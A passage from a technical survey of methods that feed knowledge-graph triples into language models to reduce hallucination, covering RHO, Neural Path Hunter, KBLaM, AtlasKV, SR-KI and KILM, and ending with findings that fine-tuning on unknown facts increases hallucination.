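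ASGARD's ROUGE scores show a similar pattern. Its encoder uses token vectors from pretrained RoBERTa, but its decoder does not start from pretrained weights. On CNN/DailyMail, the document-level graph raised ROUGE-1 from 39.55 to 40.38 before reinforcement learning, and ASGARD reached 43.93 with both rewards. BART scored 44.16 after fine-tuning alone.

Pretraining thus provided much of the benefit that the graph had provided in these systems, and on XSum it provided more than the graph had. Triples may still be useful to a pretrained model, since none of these experiments added a graph to a fully pretrained encoder-decoder, and in all of them the triples only repeated what the article contained.

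### Facts from outside the conversation

Triples can help a chatbot more, because they can supply facts that are missing from the conversation. OpenDialKG is a set of English conversations in which annotators linked the turns to triples from a large knowledge graph. The simplest way to use the triples is to write them into the input as text. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 this way and had three annotators check each of 1,500 replies. Even with the right triples in its input, the model hallucinated in 21% of replies when it always chose the most probable token, and in 40% when it sampled from the top 20.

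Most of these hallucinations were extrinsic. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it adds text that matches no valid triple in the part of the graph around the current topic, and intrinsic if it misuses a subject or object from that part. The training data made extrinsic errors more likely, since 54.8% of the human replies in OpenDialKG name entities that neither the conversation nor the nearby triples support.

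Neural Path Hunter corrects a reply after the model has written it. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2 replied that Dahl also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. A classifier, the critic, flags the two titles as hallucinated, and the system masks them. A language model takes the conversation, the triples and the masked reply as input and produces a query vector for each gap. The system then scores nearby triples against each query and inserts the entity from the best match. Here it fills the gaps with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

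The critic was trained on artificial errors. In 60% of them, a program replaced an entity with an unsupported one of the same type, and in the other 40% it swapped the subject and object. On 500 replies with human labels, 83% of what the critic flagged was hallucinated, but it found only 61% of the hallucinated text. The retrieval part also needed negative examples, which a loss term used to train it to score the correct entity above wrong ones. Without that term, its first choice was correct in 2% of cases instead of 73%.

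Among 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged, human judges found hallucination in 97.5% before correction and 56.5% afterwards. The share they considered fluent fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. The method replaces only entities, so it cannot repair a false statement whose entities are all correct.

### How RHO adds the graph to BART

*RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the input vectors, so that the model has the graph's information before it generates text. It keeps BART's architecture and pretrained weights. The paper's example is a conversation about the film *X-Men 2*, with a graph that contains the triple (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer). RHO follows the definitions in the survey by Ji and Lee's group, under which naming Patrick Stewart as the director is an intrinsic hallucination and adding the unsupported date "in 2004" is an extrinsic one.

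RHO first needs a vector for every entity and relation in the graph. It gets them from TransE, a method that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, developed for predicting missing triples. TransE represents a relation as a step from one entity to another. For a true triple with head $h$, relation $\ell$ and tail $t$, the vectors should satisfy $h+\ell\approx t$. Training compares each true triple with a corrupted one, in which a random entity replaces the head or the tail, and minimises

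$$\sum\big[\gamma+d(h+\ell,\,t)-d(h'+\ell,\,t')\big]_+$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\gamma$ is a margin, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The loss for a pair is zero when the corrupted triple's distance exceeds the true triple's by at least the margin.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, *X-Men 2* is (0.6, 0.8), "directed by" is (0.4, −0.8) and Bryan Singer is (1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Adding the film and relation vectors gives (1, 0), which matches Singer's vector, so the true triple has distance 0. If the corrupted triple replaces Singer with Patrick Stewart, whose vector is (0.8, 0.6), its distance is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.2, and training moves Stewart's vector further from (1, 0).

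Such vectors preserve the graph only approximately. If Singer directed two films, adding the "directed by" vector to either film's vector should give Singer's vector, which pushes the films' vectors together. Bordes and colleagues also note that TransE can fail when a fact depends on the combination of both entities and the relation, not just on pairs of them. On a test set from the database Freebase, TransE ranked the correct entity among its top ten candidates in 47.1% of cases. On OpenDialKG, Ji, Liu and colleagues obtained 71.05%, more than with any of the five other methods they tried.

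RHO then links the conversation to the graph. A tool named FLAIR recognises that the tokens "X", "-", "Men" and "2" refer to the entity *X-Men 2*, and RHO links mentions of relations as well. Each linked token receives the TransE vector of its entity or relation, after a mapping $M$ that fits it to the size of BART's token vectors. Ji, Liu and colleagues call this local grounding:

$$w_{\text{local}}=\begin{cases}M(e)&\text{if the token belongs to a linked entity } e\\ M(r)&\text{if it belongs to a linked relation } r\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

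All four tokens of "X-Men 2" get the same vector. It identifies the film, but it doesn't state which facts about the film matter in this conversation. For that, RHO builds a memory with one entry per relevant triple, made by joining the vectors of the subject, relation and object and projecting them to the size of a token vector. Each linked token then attends to the memory $K$, which is the global grounding:

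$$w_{\text{global}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{wK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)K$$

Here $w$ is BART's own vector for the token and $d$ is its length. For the tokens of "X-Men 2", the triple about the film's director should get more weight than a less relevant one. Because the memory contains all the relevant triples, a token can also receive information about entities several steps away in the graph. The global vector is zero for unlinked tokens.

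The encoder's input for each token is the sum of the three vectors:

$$\tilde w=w+w_{\text{local}}+w_{\text{global}}$$

RHO adds vectors at BART's input and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it can use pretrained weights. FASum could not, because it adds an attention module inside every decoder layer. RHO also writes the triples into the input as text, after the words "Given the knowledge".

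Finally, BART generates several candidate replies with beam search, and a reranker picks one. The reranker is a recurrent network that walks through the graph one relation at a time, given the conversation and a candidate. It scores each candidate by the probability of walking the path of triples that belongs to the conversation:

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{n}\prod_{t}p(a_t\mid H,R_n,a_{<t})$$

where $H$ is the conversation, $R_n$ a candidate and $a_t$ a step along the path. In the example the path leads from *X-Men 2* to Bryan Singer and then, following "directed by" backwards, to *Superman Returns*. Of three candidates, RHO chooses the one that best fits this path.

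### Encoder or reranker

Ji, Liu and colleagues report that, compared with GPT-2 plus Neural Path Hunter, the best earlier system, their model raised the score on FEQA, a question-answering metric, by 17.54%, from 40.83 to 47.99. Human judges found 32.93% fewer hallucinated replies, a drop from 27.33% to 18.33% of all replies. Compared with BART plus Neural Path Hunter, the FEQA gain is 13.2% and the reduction in hallucinations is 26.7%, so part of the improvement comes from using BART instead of GPT-2.

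| System (OpenDialKG) | FEQA | QuestEval | ROUGE-L | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.00 | 42.75 | 33.33 | – |
| BART + Neural Path Hunter | 42.41 | 43.56 | 34.99 | 75.00% |
| RHO, local grounding only | 43.04 | 44.37 | 39.95 | – |
| RHO, global grounding only | 40.65 | 43.84 | 39.54 | – |
| RHO, both, no reranker | 45.96 | 46.03 | 39.51 | 80.67% |
| RHO, complete | 47.99 | 46.41 | 38.45 | 81.67% |

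The encoder accounts for most of the improvement. The complete system scores 8.99 FEQA points higher than plain BART, and 6.96 of those points (77%) come before the reranker is added. On QuestEval, the share is 90%. Local grounding helps more than the memory, but together they raise FEQA by more than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that the memory is more useful once the tokens identify their entities. The encoder's share may include some effect of the "Given the knowledge" wording, which has no separate row in the results.

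The reranker made almost no difference in the human evaluation. Judges gave three verdicts on each of 100 replies per system, so the rise from 80.67% to 81.67% amounts to three verdicts out of 300. The reranker's design may explain this, since it rewards a reply for covering the path of triples but cannot directly penalise an addition such as "in 2004". In one example, the chosen reply about Natalie Portman mentions that *No Strings Attached* is a romantic comedy, a fact from the graph that the first candidate had left out. This improved coverage but did not remove a false statement, because the first candidate contained none.

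RHO produced extrinsic hallucinations (additions) in 10.00% of replies, compared with 15.33% for BART plus Neural Path Hunter, and intrinsic hallucinations (contradictions) in 7.67%, compared with 9.33%. Unlike ASGARD, RHO reduced extrinsic hallucinations more than intrinsic ones. An external graph can supply the fact that a reply needs, so the model is less likely to invent one.

These results come from a single dataset, and absolute scores vary between papers. The same kind of GPT-2 model scored 26.54 on FEQA in the Neural Path Hunter paper and 39.60 when Ji, Liu and colleagues measured it. Comparisons within their table are more reliable. They also adapted KG-BART, an earlier system that adds a graph to BART for commonsense reasoning, and it scored 41.87 on FEQA, 2.87 points above plain BART. This supports the conclusion that triples can still help a pretrained model.

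### Where these methods fail

Extraction tools can miss facts or create false ones. Even with the dependency parser, FTSum had no facts for 4% of its sentences. For a sentence about the golfer Davis Love, it found no useful fact in the main clause and produced the fragment "love in the world cup of golf". Another sentence reported that the space shuttle Atlantis had separated from the Mir station after three days of "test runs". The extraction treated "runs" as a verb and produced the false fact that Atlantis runs after three days of tests. FTSum's headline used only the correct fact about the separation, but its design did not guarantee this.

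Extracted triples also depend on wording. Huang and colleagues' survey gives the example of "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama", which state the same fact but yield different triples. In a graph like FASum's, the two relations become separate nodes, and the model has to learn that they mean the same thing.

With an external graph, entity linking replaces extraction, and the linker can choose the wrong entity. *The Witches* may be a book or a film, and if the linker picks the wrong one, the model adds the wrong vector to every token of the title. The mistake is hard to notice from the input because the text of the conversation stays the same. Global grounding can add to the problem if the memory contains triples about the wrong entity. RHO's rule for matching tokens is also loose as written, because it accepts any token that forms part of a linked mention. The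 "2" in "at 2 o'clock" could therefore receive the vector for *X-Men 2*.

A correct link does not help if the triple is wrong. In a conversation about sports teams, RHO received the triple (Todd Walker, drafted, Minnesota Twins) and replied that the Twins had drafted Walker. Ji, Liu and colleagues argue that the relation should have been "dragged", since the human reply was a complaint that Walker drags the team down. They classify RHO's reply as an intrinsic hallucination, although it agrees with the triple. A system that follows its graph closely will repeat the graph's errors, and those errors will be counted as correct if faithfulness is scored against the same graph.

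Missing facts are a more common problem, because no graph is complete. When a user asked for the genre of *Windtalkers*, the only triple available was that Nicolas Cage starred in it. RHO's reply described it as a science-fiction film. The human-written reference reply called it a thriller, which the triple and the conversation don't support either. Training on such replies teaches the model to guess, and adding vectors for the film and the actor doesn't correct this.

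The decoder can fail to use the right fact even when it is present. FTSum's gate, FASum's cross-attention and RHO's added vectors all change the probabilities of the next token, but none of them rules a token out. Ji, Liu and colleagues describe replies that leave out one of the triples, such as Batman's romance with Catwoman. They also found a reply that inserted "The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt has genre Autobiography" almost word for word, which would count as faithful but makes the conversation unnatural.

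Larger models that receive triples as text are also free to add content that the triples don't contain. Ji, Liu and colleagues gave 50 of the test conversations, with their triples, to an early version of ChatGPT. Its replies combined the triples with knowledge from its training and contained many statements that could not be confirmed from the input. In one case, the triple included a song by Luke Bryan, and the reply added a second song that was not in the input.

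## Adding fact triples to the attention layers of a large language model

RHO adds its facts once, to the vectors that enter BART's encoder. In a decoder-only model, facts can instead join the keys and values in every attention layer. *KBLAM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) does this for Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without changing the model's own weights. The system can hold more than 10,000 triples on one 80 GB graphics processor, although the model's context window is only about 8,000 tokens.

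### One key and one value per fact

KBLaM stores a triple as a name, a property and a value. The Norvik example becomes (Norvik, founder, Lars Holm), because a question usually supplies the first two parts and asks for the third. A sentence encoder, a separate pretrained network that turns a whole phrase into one vector, reads "The founder of Norvik" to produce a key and "Lars Holm" to produce a value. The encoder in the main experiments gives vectors of 1,536 numbers, which do not fit Llama's attention layers. KBLaM therefore has two trained matrices for every layer $l$, called adapters, that convert them:

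$$\tilde k_m^{\,l}=\tilde W_K^{\,l}\,f(\text{“The founder of Norvik”}),\qquad \tilde v_m^{\,l}=\tilde W_V^{\,l}\,f(\text{“Lars Holm”})$$

Here $f$ is the sentence encoder and $m$ is the index of the fact. A fact's key and value take up as much space as those of one ordinary token, however long the fact is.

In KBLaM, token $n$ of the prompt attends to all $M$ facts as well as to itself and the tokens before it:

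$$\tilde y_n=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\tilde w_{n,m}}\,\tilde v_m+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{w_{n,i}}\,v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\tilde w_{n,m}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{w_{n,i}}}$$

The usual match between the query of token $n$ and the key of token $i$ is $w_{n,i}$. The match between token $n$ and fact $m$ is $\tilde w_{n,m}$, which uses a second query computed from the same token with another trained matrix. Facts and prompt tokens share a fixed total attention weight. If "Norvik" in the question "Who is the founder of Norvik?" matches the fact's key strongly, the layer's output moves towards the vector for "Lars Holm". The facts have no queries, so they do not attend to one another or to the prompt. With no facts, the formula reduces to Llama's ordinary attention.

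Because the facts are independent, their order makes no difference, and correcting one means encoding one new vector. If the facts were in the prompt instead, each token's vectors would depend on all the text before it, so a change near the beginning would force the system to recompute everything after it.

### Counting the comparisons

For $M$ facts and a prompt of $N$ tokens, the work in each of KBLaM's attention layers grows with $(M+N)N$. If the facts are instead put in the prompt as text, at $T$ tokens each, the work grows with $(MT+N)^2$. With 10,000 facts of 20 tokens each and a question of 50 tokens, the prompt with the facts as text has 200,050 tokens, and each layer makes about 20 billion comparisons between queries and keys. KBLaM compares each of the 50 question tokens with the 10,000 facts and with the question up to that token, which makes 501,275 comparisons, about 1/40,000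 as many.

Much of this advantage disappears if the system processes the pasted text once and stores its keys and values. Each new question then takes about 10 million comparisons, 20 times as many as in KBLaM. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool picks a few relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, needs fewer than either method. With five retrieved facts, the prompt has 150 tokens and a layer makes 11,325 comparisons.

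Comparisons are only part of the computation, however. The 100 retrieved tokens also pass through the rest of the network, while KBLaM's facts only take part in attention. Wang and colleagues found that KBLaM generated tokens faster than Llama with five retrieved triples at every size they tried, even though they assumed that the search took no time. With 512 triples, KBLaM used about as much memory as retrieval, and each further fact adds to its memory use.

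### Training on invented facts

Training the adapters and the extra query matrices takes one to two days on a single processor. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent about 45,000 names, each with a description, an objective and a purpose. They asked for content unrelated to the name ("Posh Poodle" is a line of organic teas), so that Llama would have to use the triple. Each training example has 10 to 100 triples, a question and its answer, and the loss is the standard log loss on the answer. For a tenth of the questions, the triples don't contain the answer, and the reference answer is a fixed apology. The training is meant to teach a general conversion from the encoder's vectors to Llama's, whereas fine-tuning on facts stores the facts in the weights.

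On invented triples that were not in the training data, KBLaM's answers scored about as well as those of Llama with the same triples in its prompt. The comparison stopped at 200 triples because Llama ran out of memory with more in its prompt. KBLaM did worse on triples extracted from the emails of the energy company Enron, though still better than Llama without any facts. One Enron triple gives the oil company Unocal's objective as securing funds from OPIC, a US government agency, for offshore projects. KBLaM answered that the objective was to secure offshore oil and gas reserves, which is an intrinsic hallucination in Maynez and colleagues' sense. Llama repeated the objective correctly when the triple was in its prompt.

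Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-length vector may not preserve a fact word for word. They consider this acceptable for descriptions but a problem for exact names and numbers. A triple such as (Anna Berg, joined Norvik in, 2019) consists mostly of names and numbers.

The invented triples were also very uniform, with only three properties. *AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with 20,000 triples from a large knowledge graph. The method hides one entity of each triple and uses a language model to turn the relation into a noun, so that "because" becomes "cause" and a key can be "the cause of John founded StockLemon.com". The ratio of distinct properties to triples rose from 0.003% to 7.9%.

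### Finding one fact among thousands

The prompt and the facts share a fixed amount of attention, so with thousands of facts the prompt would get almost no weight. To prevent this, KBLaM multiplies the facts' exponentials by 100/$M$ when it answers questions, where $M$ is the number of facts and 100 is the largest number of facts in a training example. The relevant fact can still lose most of its weight to other facts. Suppose it has a match of 5 and all others have a match of 0. Among 100 facts, it receives $e^5/(e^5+99)$, or 60%, of the weight that goes to facts, but among 10,000 it receives only 1.5%. The scaling doesn't change these percentages because it shrinks all the facts' exponentials equally.

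Wang and colleagues report little loss of performance at 10,000 triples, but later tests found a steep decline. Huang, Tsang and colleagues measured how often the right fact got the most attention in layer 15, the layer where KBLaM's lookup had been most accurate. They used the Enron triples and ATLAS-CC, a graph with far more varied properties.

| Facts available | KBLaM, Enron | AtlasKV, Enron | KBLaM, ATLAS-CC | AtlasKV, ATLAS-CC |
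|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.9% | 76.4% | 23.6% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 56.4% | 10.9% | 83.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 27.3% | 3.6% | 61.8% |

More varied training data did not stop the decline, but it clearly helped, particularly on ATLAS-CC, whose triples went through the same conversion as AtlasKV's training data.

Yu, Huang and Liu (2025), in *SR-KI*, found an even sharper drop. They gave Qwen2.5-7B facts in Chinese from the database Wikidata, paired each fact with a random capital letter as its ID, and asked the model for both the fact and its ID. KBLaM returned the right ID in 97% of cases with 100 entries, 78% with 1,000 and under 1% with 10,000. Their formula for KBLaM's attention does not include the factor 100/$M$. If their rerun also left it out, the model may have attended too little to the question, which would explain part of the drop. The factor cannot directly explain the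 decline in the table, because it does not change how a layer ranks the facts.

SR-KI itself trains the ranking. To find the best layer for it, Yu and colleagues put the right facts into one layer at a time and random facts into all the others. Answers were best when the right facts were in layer 25. They then added a loss at that layer:

$$\mathcal L_a=-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{\exp(a_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal N_j}\exp(a_i/\tau)}$$

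Here $J$ is the number of relevant facts, $a_i$ is the match between fact $i$ and the prompt, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and $\mathcal N_j$ contains relevant fact $j$ and the irrelevant facts with the highest matches. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.05, magnifies the differences between matches. The loss falls when a relevant fact's match increases relative to those of the irrelevant facts in $\mathcal N_j$. When answering a question, SR-KI keeps the 100 facts with the highest matches in layer 25 and uses only those in all later layers.

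After this change, ID accuracy was 95% with 1,000 entries, 78% with 10,000 and 69% with 40,000. With 40,000 entries, layer 25 still ranked 96% of the needed entries in its top 100. Many of the remaining errors must therefore arise after the search, when the model has the right entry but does not use it correctly.

AtlasKV narrows the search by grouping similar keys into clusters and the clusters into larger ones, with an average key for each. For a billion facts, there are 1,000 top-level keys. The system compares the prompt with these and keeps the 128 best matches, then compares it with the 128,000 keys below them and keeps 64, and then chooses 16 facts from the 64,000 below those. That makes 193,000 comparisons per prompt token instead of a billion. The system stores the keys in ordinary memory and loads them only when needed, so the graphics processor uses less than 20 GB of memory.

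The billion-fact experiment measured memory use but did not test accuracy. The main accuracy tests stop at 10,000 facts, where there are only about 22 top-level keys and the first step discards nothing. Even at that size, the hierarchy lowered accuracy on ATLAS-CC from 61.8% to 40.0%. It also raised the average time per answer from 2.1 to 6.2 seconds, because the system has to move keys between the two kinds of memory.

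### When the model ignores the injected fact

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) describes four failed attempts to add a memory to Qwen3-4B without changing its weights. In one, Wind averaged the embeddings of a fact's parts and added the result to the model's internal vectors, but this did not change the output. Training a projection to produce better vectors had no effect either. Replacing the vectors near the last layer made the model repeat a word endlessly ("Mark Mark Mark"). Finally, Wind trained an injector together with the rest of the system, but it memorised its training facts, reaching 100% accuracy on them and 0% on held-out facts.

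Wind's explanation is that the frozen model can only process vectors similar to its own. Wind therefore takes the value from the model itself. In its last step, a language model compares its final vector with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more probable. Wind uses the row for "chef" as the value of a fact whose answer is "chef", so attending to the fact makes that word more likely. The value needs no training, and the method works for any token. The system injects the fact in layer 35 of 36 and only for the first generated token, because otherwise the repetition returns. One token is enough for "chef", but for a name such as "Lars Holm" the model would have to supply the remaining tokens itself.

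The complete system retrieved the right answer for 94.4% of 54 clean inputs, but for only 19.4% of 36 inputs with filler words, omissions or implied subjects. Accuracy fell mainly because the system often misidentified the relation when it extracted a fact, so better injection would not have helped.

KBLaM's adapters avoided pure memorisation, possibly because they were trained on 120,000 different triples. Huang, Tsang and colleagues offer some evidence that adapters of this kind learn to look facts up. They trained one version on correct pairs of keys and values and another on random pairs. The losses were almost the same at first, but after a certain number of steps the loss on the correct pairs dropped sharply, while the loss on the random pairs kept falling slowly.

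### Graph embeddings as a second kind of input

Another approach leaves the attention layers unchanged and treats the graph as a separate modality, much as some models take in images as vectors alongside text. *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) introduces GraLan, a system of this kind for question answering. GraLan first selects the part of a graph that surrounds the entities in the question. A graph network computes vectors for the nodes in this subgraph, and a trained module aligns them with the question. The frozen language model then receives a single sequence containing a vector for the whole subgraph, vectors for the most relevant nodes and the ordinary tokens of the question.

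GraLan keeps connections between triples that KBLaM loses. To find American presidents whose fathers were also president, a system has to combine triples about family with triples about office. GraLan's graph network passes information along those links before the language model receives it, whereas KBLaM and AtlasKV encode each triple separately, which Huang, Tsang and colleagues acknowledge hinders reasoning over several steps. But GraLan uses a classifier to pick its answer from the entities in the subgraph instead of generating text. It can choose the wrong entity but cannot invent one, so its accuracy does not show how often a model with graph embeddings would hallucinate in free text.

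### Injected vectors against retrieved text

Text in the prompt preserves a fact's wording better than a vector does. Yu and colleagues tested this with 100 entries, using BERTScore to measure how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones. Qwen with all entries in its prompt scored 0.985, KBLaM 0.873 and SR-KI 0.855. Qwen was worse at returning the right ID, with 67% against 97% for KBLaM and 98% for SR-KI. Huang, Tsang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from 0 to 1, and answers based on triples pasted into the prompt scored above 0.9. However, pasting more than 100 triples required too much memory.

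For a large collection, the more relevant comparison is with retrieval, which pastes only the entries a search finds into the prompt. Yu and colleagues compared only the search step. With 40,000 entries, SR-KI ranked the needed ones at the top in 80% of cases, against 71% for a standard search by vector similarity and 36% for a keyword search. SR-KI had been trained on questions of this form, but the encoder used in the standard search had not. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the language model would have answered better with the retrieved entries in its prompt.

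*Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) adds triples to a frozen language model without training adapters. The model reads a short sentence for each triple, such as "SFTSV infection causes fever", and the system stores the key and value vectors that the model's layers compute. To answer a question, the system follows links in the graph to find relevant triples, loads their stored vectors and also places the original source sentences in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one. The last two columns differ in the injected vectors.

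| Test and model | Model alone | RAG | Graph search, text only | Graph search, text and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 20.0 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 16.7 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| MedHopQA, Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 34.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral | 30.8 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| MedHopQA, Mistral | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 33.3 |

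Most of the improvement comes from retrieving text and, on several tests, from using the graph to find it. Adding the vectors produced one more correct answer out of 120 on HotpotQA with Qwen and no gain on Natural Questions with Mistral. The only large gain was on MedHopQA with Mistral. MedHopQA answers are drug identifiers in a strict format, and Ju and colleagues attribute RAG's near-zero scores mainly to malformed identifiers. The vectors may therefore have helped with the format as much as with the facts. When the system injected vectors for retrieved sentences instead of triples, both models did worse on Natural Questions and HotpotQA than with no added information.

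Injected knowledge is also not clearly easier to update than a retrieval system. Replacing a fact in KBLaM is much easier than retraining a model, but a retrieval system only needs the document replaced and its search index updated. KBLaM also needs the document converted to triples, so it includes any mistakes the extraction tool makes. Its remaining advantage is speed when many questions draw on the same moderately sized collection of facts.

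### Refusing to answer and writing without invention

A model should refuse to answer when it finds no relevant fact, and Wang and colleagues tested this with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions per run. As the number of triples grew, KBLaM wrongly refused more of the answerable questions, but Llama with pasted triples deteriorated faster. KBLaM refused about the same share of unanswerable questions throughout, so a larger collection did not lead to more invented answers. Yu and colleagues, however, found that both KBLaM and SR-KI had trouble refusing as the collection grew, and that training the attention made refusals less reliable. SR-KI's selection may contribute to this, because the later layers always receive the 100 best matches, even if none is relevant. Huang, Tsang and colleagues did not test refusals.

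Refusal tests only cover questions whose answer is missing. A model can also report the right fact and then add something unsupported, which is common in longer text. KBLaM's open-ended questions come closest to testing this because they ask for a fact and an opinion about it, but their grading accepts additions. In one example that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 to guide its grading, the evidence says only that an app makes users more productive, yet an answer adding that it helps them organise their tasks gets full marks. That is reasonable for a question that invites speculation, but it means that a high-scoring answer may still contain unsupported claims.

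Ju and colleagues report hallucination scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and FEVER, which tests whether a model can tell if evidence supports a claim. Both tests score a choice between given options. The results are hard to interpret because Ju and colleagues label higher values as worse in their chart, but in the text they praise the full system for the highest value on one version of TruthfulQA, 94.5%. Adding vectors to graph search made all three scores worse if lower is better, but if higher is better, the model without any retrieval beat the full system on the other version of TruthfulQA, 35.6% to 22.2%.

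KBLaM, AtlasKV, SR-KI and Knowledge Capsules thus report no count of unsupported statements in free text comparable to the human judgments of RHO's replies. Their results show that a large language model can use injected triples to answer questions, but not that it hallucinates less in a summary or conversation than it would with the same facts in its prompt.

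## Training facts into the model's weights

KBLaM leaves the language model's weights fixed and supplies the facts separately. An older approach trains the facts into the weights, so the model can recall them without a graph. A program turns each triple into text and hides part of it, and training continues until the model can supply the hidden part. For example, the program might turn (Lars Holm, founded, Norvik) into the question "Who founded Norvik?", and the model learns to answer "Lars Holm".

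*Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants, such as masking the most important entities, or replacing entities with wrong ones to improve the model's ability to recognize factual consistency.

### Expressing facts and storing them

Chen, Su and colleagues (2020), in *KGPT*, took Wikipedia sentences with several links and paired each with Wikidata triples about the linked entities. They kept only pairs in which the sentence shared enough words with the graph around its entities. They describe the result as over 1.8 million pairs of graph and text, although their table of statistics lists 7 million sentences and 1.8 million entities. An encoder reads the triples, and a decoder learns to write the sentence with the ordinary log loss. The decoder can also copy words from the triples:

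$$P(y_i=w)=p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{voc}}(w)+(1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{j:\,x_j=w}\alpha_j$$

Here $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability of choosing from the vocabulary, and $\alpha_j$ is the attention on input token $j$.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on WebNLG, a dataset of triples with human-written descriptions. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much its word sequences overlap with those descriptions. Pretraining raised the score from 61.79 to 64.11 when the model was fine-tuned on all the training data, and from 5.1 to 40.2 when it was fine-tuned on 5%. Human raters also found fewer invented facts in the pretrained model's descriptions of 100 test inputs. None of WebNLG's triples had occurred in pretraining, so the model improved by getting better at expressing the facts in its input, not by recalling facts stored during pretraining.

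Xu, Namazifar and colleagues (2023), in *KILM*, trained BART to store facts. In a Wikipedia article that mentions the Joker, a program puts markers around the name and adds a short description, "Fictional character throughout the DC Universe". It then masks the description, and BART has to restore it. If the description has tokens $k_1,\dots,k_L$ and $X$ is the masked text, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{kn}}=-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(k_l\mid y_{<k_l},X)$$

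where $y_{<k_l}$ is the output before token $k_l$. The surrounding text matters because a name such as "Titanic" can mean a ship or a film. Xu and colleagues combined this loss with BART's original pretraining task, and BART kept its performance on general language tests.

They then fine-tuned both models on Wizard of Wikipedia without the snippets, so the models had to use facts stored in their weights. On familiar topics, KILM won or tied on avoiding hallucination in 60.3% of human comparisons, against 48.4% for ordinary BART, and its replies were about as informative. On question answering, KILM did better than BART when the prompt contained example questions, but mostly worse without them.

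KILM's special format may not explain its gains. Xu and colleagues also trained BART on plain sentences of the form "entity is description". This version matched KILM's word overlap on Wizard of Wikipedia and improved similarly on question answering. The format made a large difference only on tasks that resembled it, such as working out which entity a name refers to. The judges did not rate the plain version for hallucination.

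### What happens to old facts

The main objection to this kind of training is that, over thousands of examples, it may also teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it has any basis for the answer. Even if nothing in the model's weights indicates who founded Norvik, the loss rewards it for answering "Lars Holm". The model could then invent answers to other questions, including some that it used to answer correctly.

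Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used EntityQuestions, a set of short questions made from Wikidata triples, and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. The usual definition is broader and includes errors about facts the model never learned.

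They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples to find out what the model knew. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories and fine-tuned a separate model on each, using the same number of examples every time. The last two columns give each model's accuracy on the whole test set, at its best point in training and after 50 passes through the data.

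| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Best point | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some random draws right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The overall figures are low because the test set includes many questions the model could not answer to begin with. On HighlyKnown test questions alone, the accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

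The model learned unknown facts slowly. With a training set that was half known and half unknown, accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. It then fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as the model learned the rest. A simple linear formula fitted accuracy well across all the mixtures:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

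$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Learning an unknown example therefore hurts performance slightly more than learning a known one helps. The pattern also held for kinds of questions absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give unsupported answers.

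### Stopping early, filtering and refusing

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. Filtering them out also prevented most of the later decline. Both remedies work because the model does not learn the new facts, so they suit a developer who wants to teach a task or a style but not one who wants to add knowledge. Filtering can be too strict, since training on MaybeKnown facts gave better results than training on HighlyKnown ones.

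A third remedy is to keep the unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". A model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered about 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% wrongly. The model that always answered got 43% right and 57% wrong. Longer training did not change the first model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

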